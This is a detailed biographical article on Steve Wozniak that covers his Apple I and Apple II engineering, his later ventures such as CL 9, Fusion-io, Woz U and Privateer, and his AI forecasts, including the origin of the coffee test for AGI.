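# Steve Wozniak: from Apple co-founder to commentator on AI

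## How did Wozniak become an engineer, and what did he design at Apple?

Steve Wozniak (born 1950) is an American engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976 and designed its first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *Steve Wozniak Giving an Interview at the Computer History Museum* (2008) describes the Apple II as one of the best-selling personal computers of the 1970s and early 1980s. Wozniak gave up active work at Apple in 1985, but reporters and conference organizers still want his opinion on new technology. Fortune (2017) called him a revered figure in Silicon Valley. His reputation rests mostly on work he did between 1975 and 1978 and on his habit, formed long before, of designing circuits with as few chips as possible.

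### Computers on paper

Wozniak grew up in what became Silicon Valley, the son of an engineer. In eighth grade he found diagrams of two circuits, one that added binary numbers and one that subtracted them. They were nearly alike, so he added a switch and a few extra parts to make one circuit do both. The Air Force gave it the prize for the best electronics project at a science fair open to students up to twelfth grade, as he recalled in Invention & Technology's *I Thought Computers Were Just An Interesting Hobby*.

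Wozniak's high school had no computer, so a teacher arranged for him to program at a local company once a week. He found a computer manual there and began redesigning commercial machines for fun, according to Rutgers' *Apple Cofounder Steve Wozniak Inspires Entrepreneurs to 'Write Their Own Book'*. He could not afford the parts, so the designs stayed on paper. He estimated that there were about 50 in an interview with BYTE magazine, Williams and Moore's *The Apple Story, Part 1* (1984). Whenever a manufacturer released a better chip, he redid an old design, trying to cut it from 44 chips to 42.

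Wozniak learned more from the Data General Nova than from any other machine. Most minicomputers of the late 1960s had dozens of separate arithmetic instructions, and a designer needed extra logic to tell them apart. The Nova used a single 16-bit format for them, in which two bits chose a register, three chose the operation, and another set the carry. Wozniak saw that he could connect those bits directly to the control pins of standard chips. His Nova design needed half as many chips as his other designs and was just as good a computer, he said in Livingston's *Steve Wozniak, Co-Founder, Apple Computer* (2007), an interview for the book *Founders at Work*.

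In 1968 Wozniak went to the University of Colorado, where he took a graduate computing course as a freshman and got an A plus. He also ran so many programs that the university put him on probation for "computer abuse", he told a television interviewer (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Steve Wozniak, 1992*). Some biographies say instead that he was expelled. He came home, studied at De Anza College in Cupertino, worked for a year as a programmer and started at Berkeley in 1971.

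Wozniak finally built a computer in 1970 or 1971 (accounts differ). The chip maker Signetics gave him parts, and he and a neighbor, Bill Fernandez, soldered them together in Fernandez's garage while drinking cream soda. The "Cream Soda Computer" had about 20 chips and 256 bytes of memory. It worked until someone from a newspaper came to photograph it and, as Wozniak tells it, Fernandez stepped on the power cable and sent 35 volts through everything. Fernandez also introduced Wozniak to Steve Jobs, a younger student at Fernandez's high school who liked electronics and pranks.

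Wozniak and Jobs's first joint business was selling blue boxes, devices that imitated the telephone network's control tones to make free long-distance calls. Wozniak designed the device and Jobs proposed selling it, a division of work they largely kept afterward.

After his third year of college, Wozniak took time off to earn money for the fourth. Hewlett-Packard (HP) hired him to work on calculators, and he liked the job so much that he meant to stay for life. He didn't finish his Berkeley degree until the 1980s. At night he worked on side projects, including the board for Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Jobs was working at Atari, whose founder, Nolan Bushnell, was annoyed that new games were taking 150 to 170 chips. Bushnell had seen a version of Pong that Wozniak had made with about 30, and he offered $700 for a Breakout with fewer than 50 chips and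 $1,000 for one with fewer than 40. Jobs set a deadline of four days. Wozniak's first design had 42 chips and the working board had 44. Jobs told him they had been paid $700, but about twelve years later Wozniak learned that Atari had paid Jobs more.

Wozniak told Livingston that he had worked at Atari about a year before the Apple II, which suggests he did the job in 1975. Some accounts date it to 1973, but that cannot be right if Jobs joined Atari in April 1974, the date in the timeline on the website Apple II History.

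### The Apple I

The Apple I began as a terminal. Wozniak had watched someone play chess with a computer in Boston over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and he wanted to do the same from his apartment. People usually typed to distant computers on a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter that cost thousands of dollars. Wozniak instead built a circuit that displayed letters on his television, bought a keyboard for $60 and added a modem.

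In March 1975 Wozniak went to the first meeting of the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of electronics hobbyists near Palo Alto. He had expected a club about terminals, but the talk was all about the Altair 8800, a cheap computer with a microprocessor, which is a central processing unit on a single chip. He had lost touch with the field while he designed calculators, and he was embarrassed. He took a data sheet home and found that a microprocessor was much like the minicomputers he had been designing on paper since high school.

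Wozniak was not impressed by the Altair itself. It had switches, lights and 256 bytes of memory, like his Cream Soda machine from five years earlier. Its owner entered a program by setting a switch for every binary digit and read the result from a row of lights. To run a programming language, it needed at least 4 kilobytes (KB) of memory and a teletype, which he estimated brought the price to around $5,000.

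His own machine used the MOS Technology 6502, a microprocessor he could buy over the counter for about $25 when most cost hundreds. He put it on one board with his TV terminal and 4 KB of memory, with room for 8 KB. He chose dynamic memory chips, which were new, and eight of them held as much as 32 of the older static chips. A dynamic chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to keep reading and rewriting the bits before they are lost. Wozniak's terminal already had counters that stepped through the lines of the TV picture. He used them to step through the memory too, so rewriting the bits took very little extra circuitry.

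Wozniak replaced the switches with a 256-byte "monitor", a program stored permanently in two small chips that let the user type values into memory, look at what was there, and start a program at a chosen address. He could now type in his version of the programming language BASIC, about 4 KB of code, in 40 minutes. On a front panel, that would have meant setting more than 32,000 binary digits by hand. The screen displayed 60 characters a second, against 10 for a teletype. The keyboard and screen mattered because they let a person type a line and read the answer without first buying a teletype that cost more than the computer.

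Wozniak overstated the Apple I's novelty when he told Livingston that no earlier small computer had come with a keyboard and video display. Apple I buyers had to find their own keyboard, and in a 2020 thread on the SIGCIS mailing list, historians of computing pointed to rivals such as the Sphere 1 and to a SCELBI-8H with a video card from about 1974–75. Wozniak had made a narrower, more defensible claim in *The Apple-II* (Wozniak, 1977), his BYTE article on the next machine. There he wrote only that he thought the Apple I was the first microprocessor product to put display circuitry, processor, memory and power supply on one board.

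Wozniak had no plan to sell his computer. He handed out copies of the circuit diagrams at the club and helped people wire up their own. He also believed that HP had first claim on anything he designed, and he wanted HP to build the computer. He proposed an $800 machine that ran BASIC on a home television. The lab manager who heard the proposal had run HP's own $10,000 desktop BASIC computer project and knew the problems. He decided that HP could not make a hobby product, and Wozniak later agreed with him. Wozniak's interviews describe that one meeting and then, once the computer looked likely to make real money, a request that HP's legal department sent to every division. None wanted it, and HP gave him a written release. Popular accounts instead say that HP refused him five times.

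Jobs had noticed that club members wanted the computer but did not want to solder it. He suggested making bare circuit boards for $20 each and selling them for $40. Wozniak doubted that they would find the 50 buyers they needed to break even. Jobs answered that even if they lost money, at least they would have had a company. Jobs sold his van and Wozniak sold his HP calculator, and on April 1, 1976, they formed a partnership with Ronald Wayne, whom Jobs knew from Atari. Jobs and Wozniak took 45% each and Wayne took 10%. Wayne, the only partner with savings that creditors could seize, soon sold his share back for a few hundred dollars.

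Then Paul Terrell, who ran a computer store called the Byte Shop, ordered 50 machines at $500 each, provided they came assembled. (Wozniak has always remembered an order of about 100 machines for $50,000.) The pair got 30 days' credit on the parts from suppliers and delivered the machines in ten. Wozniak liked repeating digits, so the retail price was $666.66, about a third above wholesale. Apple made roughly 200. In 1984 Wozniak said that all but 25 sold, but by 2007 he put sales at 150 or fewer. The earlier figure is probably more accurate, since he gave it only eight years after the event.

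### The Apple II

The Apple I was a computer and a terminal on one board, each with its own memory. For the Apple II, Wozniak designed the two to share memory. Most of the machine's strengths came from this change. The Apple II did far more than the Apple I and, by his account, used half as many chips.

Two circuits cannot normally read the same memory at once. If the video circuit interrupts the processor to fetch the next piece of picture, programs slow down and their timing becomes unpredictable. Wozniak avoided this by using the timing of the 6502 processor. Each of its clock cycles lasts about one microsecond, and for the first 500 nanoseconds it is busy internally and doesn't use the memory. The video circuit reads a byte during that half and the processor uses the memory during the other, so the processor never waits. The video circuit constantly sweeps through memory to redraw the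 screen, which also recharges the dynamic memory chips, which leak charge, so refreshing them, Wozniak wrote, "happens to come for free".

Producing color was harder. In American color television, the picture signal includes a wave that carries the color and repeats 3.579545 million times a second (about 3.58 MHz). The wave's timing relative to a reference sets the hue. Computers of the day generated several pure color signals and mixed them, which took a lot of circuitry. The Altair's color add-on filled two boards, and Wozniak said each had more chips than the whole Apple II.

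Wozniak designed the Apple II to produce color without mixing signals. He applied for a patent on the computer on April 11, 1977, and received it in January 1979 as *Microcomputer for use with video display* (Wozniak, 1979), US patent 4,136,359. A later Apple patent on the same color scheme, *Digitally-controlled color signal generation means for use with display*, describes the timing. The computer's master clock runs at 14.31818 MHz, exactly four times the television color frequency of about 3.58 MHz. The computer stores each color as four bits and sends them out repeatedly, one per clock tick, so the pattern repeats once per cycle of the color wave. The output is only a voltage switching on and off, but because it repeats at the color frequency, the television processes it as a color signal.

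| Four-bit code | Signal during one color cycle | Color on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | one short pulse | red |
| 1000 | the same pulse, a quarter-cycle away | brown |
| 0111 | one long pulse | light blue |
| 1010 | on and off twice | gray |
| 1111 | on throughout | white |

Red and brown use the same pulse, sent at different moments. The signal for white stays on constantly, so it has no wave that a television can decode as color, and the signal for gray switches at twice the frequency a television decodes as color. The codes 0101 and 1010 produce the same gray, so the sixteen codes make only 15 colors.

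A line of the picture lasts 65 processor cycles. At 3.5 color cycles each, that makes 227.5 color cycles. The extra half cycle would make each line start out of step with the one above it, and vertical edges would look ragged. Wozniak's circuit therefore delays one count on every line by two clock ticks, or half a color cycle, which brings the total to 228 and keeps the lines in step.

The same timing gives color in the high-resolution mode, which has 280 dots across and 192 down. The computer sends out seven dots in each processor cycle, so two dots fit in one color cycle. If a program lights every other dot, the television gets one pulse per color cycle and shows violet or green, depending on whether the lit dots are in the odd or the even columns. If the program lights all the dots, the television shows white. The mode required two more chips, and Wozniak was not sure it was worth adding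 them, but Jobs told him to leave it in.

Wozniak says the idea for color came to him late one night at Atari, when he was exhausted, and that it needed one part costing less than a dollar. His memory is the only source for this, and his account has changed a little. In 1984 he described a seven-chip circuit.

Jobs and Wozniak had their one real argument over the Apple II's expansion slots, the sockets for add-on cards. Jobs wanted two slots because he thought people would need only a printer and a modem, while Wozniak wanted eight. On an Altair, each card needed about five chips to recognize when the processor was addressing it, or 40 chips for eight cards. Wozniak handled this for all eight slots with two chips on the main board, so dropping six slots would have saved no chips. He told Jobs to get another computer if he wanted two slots. Owners later used the slots for extra memory, 80-column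 displays, other programming languages and controls for factory equipment.

The Apple II also had BASIC in permanent memory, while Apple I owners had to load it first. Wozniak had never taken a course on writing a programming language. He wrote the code by hand and translated it into machine instructions himself because he could not afford the software to do it. His BASIC checked each line as the user typed it and turned it into a compact code of "nouns" (variables and numbers) and "verbs" (operations), which ran faster than the original text. It handled only whole numbers, which was a weakness for business use, but Wozniak had games in mind. He added the color commands, the paddle inputs and the speaker so that he could show the club a version of Breakout written in BASIC. He told Livingston that he programmed it in half an hour, and that he thought trying as many variations in hardware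 would have taken a lifetime.

Apple showed the computer at the West Coast Computer Faire in April 1977 and shipped the first boards on May 10, according to Apple II History.

The Apple II's weak point was the cassette recorder that stored programs. Mike Markkula, who ran marketing, wanted customers to balance their checkbooks on the machine, and that meant swapping tapes and waiting a minute each time. He asked for a floppy disk drive. Wozniak had never used one, but he wanted to see Las Vegas. The January 1978 consumer electronics show there was two weeks away, and Markkula agreed that Wozniak could come if he had a drive to demonstrate.

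A bit on tape lasted at least 500 microseconds, long enough for the processor to time it in software, but a disk delivered a new bit every four microseconds, or about four processor cycles. Wozniak did the timing with a "state machine", a small circuit that looks up its next step in a table based on its current state and what the disk has just sent. He built it from a 256-byte memory chip and a register. He then studied the circuit board of the drive, a new Shugart model that Jobs had got for him, and found that he could bypass 20 of its chips. Jobs used this finding to negotiate a lower price. The last problem was finding where each byte began in a continuous stream of bits, which Wozniak solved by writing a special pattern before the data to synchronize the circuit. At six in the morning before the show, he copied a blank disk over his only good one by mistake. He slept for a few hours,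 then rebuilt the good disk from memory and his listings. Apple began selling the drive as the Disk II later in 1978.

### Who did what

Wozniak designed nearly all of the Apple II's hardware and software, though Livingston's introduction to her interview with him credits him with all of it. In his 1977 BYTE article, he thanked his friend Allen Baum for originating the debugging software, Doug Kraul for suggestions about input and output, and Randy Wigginton and Chris Espinosa for long nights testing the BASIC. He told Williams and Moore that Baum had also worked out how each card in a slot could carry its own small program. Wigginton worked with Wozniak on the disk drive, and Rod Holt designed the Apple II's switching power supply.

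Jobs found the customers, the parts and the credit, dealt with reporters and advertisements, and oversaw the plastic case. Wozniak told Livingston that Jobs never looked at a circuit and suggested anything. This contradicts his own account from 1984, when he said Jobs had asked him why he didn't use the new dynamic memory chips in the Apple I. Wozniak was too shy to call the chipmakers, so Jobs telephoned them and talked them into giving free samples.

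Wozniak and Jobs believed they could sell 1,000 of their computers a month but had no means of building them. Commodore and Atari had both turned the computer down. Markkula, who had made his money at Intel, put up $250,000. He paid $80,000 of it for a share equal to each founder's and lent the rest. He also helped write the business plan and brought in Mike Scott as president.

Markkula's one condition was that Wozniak leave HP. Wozniak refused. He had designed two computers in his spare time and saw no reason to stop working that way, and he was afraid of having to run a company. His parents and friends called to try to change his mind, and Baum persuaded him by pointing out that he could join Apple, stay an engineer and still get rich. The next day Wozniak told his boss he was leaving at once. Apple paid him the same salary as HP, about $24,000 a year.

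## Why did Wozniak leave Apple, and what has he done since?

Wozniak stopped working at Apple twice, the first time because of an accident. On February 7, 1981, a small plane he was flying crashed just after takeoff in Scotts Valley, California, and for about five weeks he could not form new memories. He recovered but did not return to work right away. Apple had gone public two months before the crash, so he no longer needed a salary. Over the next two years he went back to college and put on two rock festivals.

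### Rocky Clark's degree

In the Los Angeles Times' *A UC Berkeley Degree Is Now the Apple of Steve Wozniak's Eye* (1986), Wozniak said that the year he took off from Berkeley in 1972 had "turned into 10 years". He went back under the name Rocky Clark, after his dog, Rocky Raccoon, and his wife's family name. He knew he would not have time to get top grades. The university knew about the alias and had his real name in its records, but he chose the alias for his diploma.

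In 1972 the computing curriculum had been too new to be rigid, but ten years later, Wozniak complained, students learned categories of problems and the "right solution" to each. His instructors disliked him doing homework on a computer, and the teaching assistants disliked his confident tone. He still resented losing marks for misspelling "paradigm".

Some biographies date Wozniak's Berkeley degree to 1986 and others to 1987, but the evidence favors 1986. The Los Angeles Times reported that May that he had finished his last few units that semester, and The New York Times' *Apple Founder To Get Degree* (1986) said he would receive a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences that Saturday. Berkeley's notice for its 2013 commencement, where he gave the keynote, lists him as "Steve Wozniak '86" in a copy on the file-sharing network LBRY. Gray's *Apple Icon Remembers Past,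 Looks to Future*, a 1998 interview for Berkeley's student newspaper, calls the degree an honorary one from 1987. Both details are probably wrong, since the reports from 1986 describe ordinary coursework.

He took those courses in 1981–82 and in the spring of 1986, according to Time magazine. During the first period he was also organizing a festival, and he did his homework between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m.

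Wozniak set up a company called Unuson, short for "unite us in song", and hired the concert promoter Bill Graham to help. The company held the US Festivals (pronounced like the word "us") in San Bernardino County in 1982 and 1983. They combined rock concerts with a technology fair. The first lost several million dollars, and Wozniak said he would give up festivals and go back to designing computers if the second did not make a profit. It did not, and he returned to Apple later in 1983. He wanted only to be an engineer there and keep up morale.

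### The 1985 departure

Wozniak came back to the Apple II division, which got little attention from Apple's managers even though it still brought in about 85% of the company's sales in early 1985. The managers, including Jobs, had put their hopes in the Macintosh, a computer with a mouse and a graphical screen that went on sale in January 1984. At the annual meeting in January 1985, the company's leaders did not mention the Apple II division or the people who worked in it.

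Wozniak left within weeks and sold most of his stock. Reporters attributed his departure to disagreements with management, quoting him as saying that Apple had "been going in the wrong direction for the last five years".

He later objected to that version. In his 2006 memoir, *iWoz*, he wrote that he left mainly because he was excited about a new invention, a remote control. Apple had become a big company, he was spending his time as its spokesman, and he preferred starting small companies with friends. He had told a Wall Street Journal reporter that he was not leaving in disgust, but the reporter used some of his criticisms of Apple. In Wozniak's view, every book since has repeated the mistake.

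The two accounts of why Wozniak left are more compatible than he allowed. He did leave to build the remote control, and he had a company running within the year. But the complaints were his own, and he made them in print before he left. In a BYTE interview published in January 1985, he blamed the failure of the Apple III, the intended successor to the Apple II, on the marketing department that had specified it. His memoir came out 21 years after his departure, when he was on good terms with Apple. Most likely, he wanted to build the remote control and found it easy to leave because of how Apple had treated the Apple II.

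Wozniak never quite resigned, either. He stayed on Apple's employee list at the lowest pay grade and was still on it in June 2024. He still represents the company at events and in interviews. A 2006 estimate put his stipend at $120,000 a year.

### CL 9 and the programmable remote

Wozniak's home theater had equipment from many manufacturers, each piece with its own remote control, and he wanted one device to control all of it. He named his company CL 9 because somebody else already had the name Cloud 9. He had not planned to take outside money, but an early Apple investor pleaded to be let in, and that investor's friends put in two or three million dollars. CL 9 hired Frog Design, which also worked for Apple, to design the device's case, but Jobs would not let Frog do the job.

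A remote control flashes infrared light in a different pattern for each button. The CL 9 CORE, which went on sale in 1987, could record those patterns from other remotes and play them back. It had 16 main keys and 16 "pages", so it could store 256 commands. A key could also trigger a series of others, so one press might turn on a television, a stereo and a video recorder in the right order. The CORE also had a clock for sending commands at a chosen time and a socket for connecting to a computer. One of its two processors was based on the 6502, the chip Wozniak had used in the Apple I and Apple II.

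Wozniak has called the device the first programmable universal remote, but it did not sell well. Established electronics companies offered cheaper remotes, and Wozniak said afterward that people preferred buttons labeled for a television or a video recorder to a general-purpose keypad. The flexibility that hobbyists had loved in the Apple II was harder to sell to television viewers. If a battery soldered inside the case ran down, the remote also lost its software, and the owner had to reload it from a computer. A company named Core International objected to the product's name as well.

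CL 9 is the clearest example of Wozniak doing real engineering after Apple. He shares the patent on its remote with an employee, Charles Van Dusen. But when only the programming remained, he hired someone to finish it so that he could spend more time with his children. He arranged to sell the business in 1988, and a company called Celadon kept selling the remote under another name.

While CL 9 was getting started, Wozniak also worked on a secret video toy with Axlon, a maker of talking teddy bears. The toy's code name was NEMO, for "Never Ever Mentioned Outside". He told the Los Angeles Times that he was "partly retired".

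### Schools and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Since sixth grade, Wozniak had wanted to be an engineer first and an elementary school teacher second. He was talking about getting a teaching credential in 1986, but The New York Times reported that he had put the plan off because of his company, CL 9. Once he sold the company, he was free to teach.

He began by giving computer labs to schools in Los Gatos, where he lived. He felt guilty about giving only equipment, so he started teaching computer classes to pupils from fifth to tenth grade and ran courses for their teachers. By 1998 this took up all his working time, he told Gray. He also ran fast internet lines to his two houses and shared the connection by microwave link with local schools, the library and a convent. In 1990 he took part in a project to put computers in Soviet schools.

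Wozniak taught primary school in person for years. *Apple co-founder Wozniak urges students to pursue technology for its own sake* (2026), the Stanford Daily's report on a talk he gave that year, overstates this by saying he taught throughout his adult life. In 1986, aged 35, he was still describing teaching as something he hoped to do later. For several of the companies that came after his teaching, there is no comparable evidence of years of in-person work.

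Also in 1990, Wozniak helped start the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that still defends free speech and privacy on computer networks. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and John Perry Barlow, a writer and Grateful Dead lyricist, led the effort. Wozniak gave some of the foundation's first money and sat on its first board. The speaker biography in Lehigh University's *Steve Wozniak* overstates his role by saying he founded it.

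### Start-ups since 2001

Wozniak went back into business in 2001 with Wheels of Zeus, whose initials spell his nickname. The company aimed to help people find lost things. An owner would attach a small tag to a briefcase or a dog and mark an area where it was allowed to be. The tag worked out its position from GPS satellites and reported it over a low-power radio network. If the tag left the area, the owner got an email or text message, and a handheld detector showed the distance and direction to the tag.

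The idea was sound, and small tracking tags later became common, but Wheels of Zeus never brought one to market. Motorola licensed the technology for its own products in 2004. Wheels of Zeus closed in March 2006, and ZonTrak bought some of its patents and other assets. Wozniak was a founder of the company and the product was close to his interests, but it is unclear from the record how much of the circuitry he designed.

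His other posts in these years were mostly on boards. In 2002 he became a director of Ripcord Networks, a telecommunications company, and of Danger, which made the Hiptop, an early smartphone. In 2006 he and two former Apple executives, Gil Amelio and Ellen Hancock, formed Acquicor to buy technology companies.

In February 2009 Fusion-io, a storage company based in Utah, hired Wozniak as chief scientist. Its product used flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A hard disk has to move an arm to the right track and wait for the platter to turn, which takes thousandths of a second. Flash has no moving parts and can return data many times faster. Fusion-io put the chips on a card that plugged directly into a server, so data did not have to pass through connections designed for slow disks. This suited large databases that constantly look up small pieces of data. In a 2012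 demonstration, eight servers with the company's cards handled a billion storage operations a second.

Fusion-io went public in June 2011, valued at about $2 billion, with Facebook and Apple as its biggest customers. SanDisk bought it in 2014 for about $1.1 billion. The company had announced its first card in September 2007, well over a year before Wozniak arrived, and one of its founders, David Flynn, had been its chief technology officer, so the main design was not Wozniak's. His fame among engineers helped a young company sell an unfamiliar product, and he probably did more as an adviser and public face than as a designer.

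He then followed some former Fusion-io executives to Primary Data, again as chief scientist. Its software moved files among different kinds of storage, so a company could keep frequently used data on fast flash and the rest on cheaper disks. Primary Data closed in 2018.

### Woz U and Efforce

In October 2017, Wozniak launched Woz U, an online school that offered courses in software development and later in cybersecurity and data science. The courses lasted about 33 weeks and cost more than $13,000. He said his experience teaching fifth graders had inspired the school. By the end of 2018, it had about 350 students.

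In October 2018 CBS News published an investigation based on interviews with two dozen current and former students and employees. They said typos in the course material caused errors in students' code, and some lectures advertised as live were outdated recordings. One student called the program "a $13,000 e-book". A former enrollment counselor described high-pressure selling.

Woz U denied the charge about its sales methods. Its president, Chris Coleman, admitted the mistakes in the course material and said the school was working on quality control. He also said that Wozniak had reviewed the curriculum. Wozniak declined to be interviewed and avoided a CBS reporter who approached him at a conference. In December 2018 Arizona officials dismissed a complaint about the school's quality. Woz U later sold its courses to employers and universities, including the University of North Dakota.

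The episode reflects badly on Wozniak. Either he reviewed the courses closely and missed mistakes that were confusing beginners, or he didn't and students were paying for a connection with him that was mostly the use of his name. His classes in Los Gatos didn't have this problem because he was there in person.

Efforce, announced at the end of 2020, was a marketplace for investing in projects that save energy, and it was further from his earlier work. A business that wanted, say, better insulation would get the money from investors and share with them what it saved on its bills. Investors held a cryptocurrency token called WOZX, and a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, would record each project's savings and divide them up. Wozniak presented the company in his role as one of its founders, and the token's name took advantage of his, but nothing in the public record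 suggests that he engineered the system. The token later lost nearly all its value.

### Privateer

Wozniak started Privateer, which tracks space debris, with Alex Fielding, his co-founder at Wheels of Zeus. They said so little about the company when they announced it in September 2021 that some people thought it would collect the debris. Fielding described the plan as the "Google Maps of space". The company soon hired Moriba Jah, an expert on orbits, as chief scientific adviser, and now counts him as a founder.

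Tracking matters because even a small fragment in low orbit moves fast enough to wreck a satellite, and each collision makes more fragments. Operators need to know where everything is and where it will be in a few days, but predictions go out of date as satellites maneuver and the thin upper atmosphere slows objects. Privateer's first product, Wayfinder, released in March 2022, combines position data to show satellites and debris on a map.

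Privateer's second idea was to reduce the number of satellites needed by having customers share the instruments on spacecraft already in orbit and pay for the data they used. It launched its first test craft, Pono 1, in late 2023.

The company then moved toward selling information about the Earth. In May 2024 it bought Orbital Insight, a Palo Alto firm that analyzes satellite images and other location data, for an undisclosed price. Privateer had raised $56.5 million the month before from investors including the Winklevoss twins, according to VCPost's *Steve Wozniak's Space Firm Privateer Buys Orbital Insight* (2024), which drew on a Reuters report. Privateer's website (2024) lists several services, including Wayfinder, monitoring for defense agencies, and tracking for energy companies.

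Privateer was still in business in April 2026, with headquarters on Maui and Fielding as chief executive, according to Astraveris' *Privateer Space* (2026). Astraveris rates the company's finances as very risky, but the data site is anonymous, so its rating deserves little weight. It lists Wozniak as a founder with no management job. This matches the pattern of his later career, since he helped start the company and drew attention to it, while Fielding runs it and Jah supplied the expertise in orbits.

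### Honors

Wozniak's major engineering awards recognize his work at Apple. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan gave him and Jobs the National Medal of Technology, the US government's highest honor in the field. The citation credits them jointly with developing and introducing the personal computer, and with starting an industry that put computing power in the hands of individuals. The National Inventors Hall of Fame recognized Wozniak's design work separately in 2000, when it inducted him for his patent on the Apple II, which names him as the sole inventor.

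The University of Colorado, which had once put Wozniak on probation, gave him an honorary doctorate in 1989. Grand Valley State University in Michigan gave him another in 2026 (WGVU News, *The Woz at GVSU*, 2026).

He received other awards for what he did with his time and money afterward. In 2014 he received the Hoover Medal, which goes to engineers for service to humanity outside their profession. In January 2026 the Tech Interactive, a science museum in San Jose, gave him its James C. Morgan Global Humanitarian Award, which is for people who use their influence to take on large human problems. Lehigh University lists Wozniak as the founding sponsor of the museum, which was then called the Tech Museum.

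## How did Wozniak become a voice on AI, and how did his forecasts change?

Wozniak has never done AI research. He became a voice on it because he spent much of his time on stage, where people asked him, as a famous computer designer, what computers would do next. When an interviewer asked in September 2007 what was keeping him busy, he mentioned "a lot of speaking engagements around the world" before his start-ups, in an interview that Hartogsohn (2008) later published in full. That same month he told a conference in Tampa that robotics and AI had caught his imagination, according to Vizard's *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He hoped people would one day program their own robots, as hobbyists had programmed the first personal computers.

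Many of his later remarks on AI came from similar occasions, including a chip maker's forum and a car-industry conference. Someone asked a question, he answered off the cuff, and news sites repeated the most striking sentence. As a result, his reasons are usually only a sentence or two long.

Wozniak was modest about his record as a forecaster. He told Hartogsohn that he and his fellow hobbyists had expected computer owners to write their own programs, and had not foreseen people storing music or video on a computer. He said they were "just accidentally right" that cheap computers made sense. In the same interview, three months after the iPhone went on sale, he expected computing to continue much as it was, with a keyboard and a screen.

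### The cup of coffee

Wozniak made his best-known forecast about AI in July 2007, in an interview for the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now. PC World published the interview in English, and Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from a few days later, quotes it at length. Wozniak said that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. Each robot would be good at a single task, and "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee".

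His reason was that people spend 10 or 20 years learning what the job takes. A robot would have to walk to a house, open the door properly, turn back after going the wrong way, find the kitchen and work out which object was the coffee machine. He argued that nobody could program all that in advance, so the robot would have to learn it. He added that a pet was smarter than any computer.

The blogger objected that Wozniak had jumped from "this is complicated" to "this can only be learned". The blogger's counterexample was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It did not have to learn chess as a child would, because its programmers had done the learning and written down the results.

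Wozniak has proved closer to the truth on that point. *Where Autonomy Works*, a robotics review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that every leading company working on the hardest household tasks now uses a model first trained on a broad range of data. But he wrongly treated the need for learning as a permanent barrier. A robot doesn't need 20 years of its own experience if it can start with what a model has learned from many other robots and homes.

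### How a prediction became a test

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. They wanted tasks that an AGI could do but a program hand-coded for one job could not. One participant remembered Wozniak's remark and used it to propose the "Wozniak Test", which most people now call the coffee test.

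The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* contains the first full description of the test. J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and writer on AI, almost certainly wrote it. He co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which reprints the test nearly word for word, and was the only co-author with a Foresight Institute address.

The test takes place in an ordinary house or apartment. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection to the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots.

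1. The robot starts at the front door. It finds the bell or knocker, or simply knocks.
2. It explains to the householder why it has come, and goes in once invited.
3. It finds the kitchen, then the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in another room.

The robot may ask questions, and it has to, since it can't otherwise know how the householder takes coffee. Nobody may help it physically.

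Hall accepted that engineers could hand-code most of the separate skills, such as recognizing a mug or planning a path for an arm, but thought the hard part was using them together in a place the engineers had never seen. The robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them", whereas in a normal robotics problem somebody has already defined the task and set out the objects. Its builders could load it with a database of every coffee machine on the market, but not with the exact movements for every machine on every counter with every kind of coffee tin. Hall also argued that anyone who wanted only coffee would find it much cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass the test was to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

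Hall thought a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week of practice in a variety of kitchens. This is roughly consistent with Wozniak's point about needing 10 or 20 years, because the child has already spent ten years walking, talking and handling objects.

In his original post, Hall called the test a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body, an early hurdle that separates those who can go on from those who can't. By 2012 he and his co-authors were making a larger claim, that it was the equivalent of a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Meanwhile a shorter version spread, in which a machine enters an average American home and works out how to make coffee. This version is easier because it leaves out the conversation at the door, the householder's taste and the serving. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* credits it to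 Wozniak, although he had only made a prediction.

At a robotics show in Chicago in March 2015, Wozniak told Weber (2015), in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*, that he expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories in the near future. Eight years earlier he had said nobody would ever build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee, but now he dared some 15-year-old inventor to do it.

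### How close robots are

Robots have been doing parts of the work of making coffee for years. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (2013) described how a Stanford team had a robot fetch a cup from a coffee shop that year. A Cornell team then built "Robobarista", which used what it knew about two or three coffee machines to work out how to use an unfamiliar one, according to Digital Trends. In 2025 engineers at the University of Edinburgh had a robot arm make coffee in response to a spoken request. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, planned the steps, and the arm opened drawers to look for a mug. Wozniak's "never" was therefore wrong if he meant that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee.

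Wozniak clearly meant a stranger's kitchen, though, and robots are much less capable there. Rivière and Denain assessed related kitchen tasks, but not coffee-making itself. They put cooking simple meals at the "early research stage" because robots had demonstrated only parts of the task. Robots were further along in cleaning a kitchen, but none had done the whole job.

Rivière and Denain's most encouraging evidence came from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that trained a model on data from about 104 homes. A robot using the model then tidied bedrooms in homes outside that data, though it often failed on the first try. The coffee test requires this kind of transfer to new places, and Rivière and Denain found that few developers had demonstrated it.

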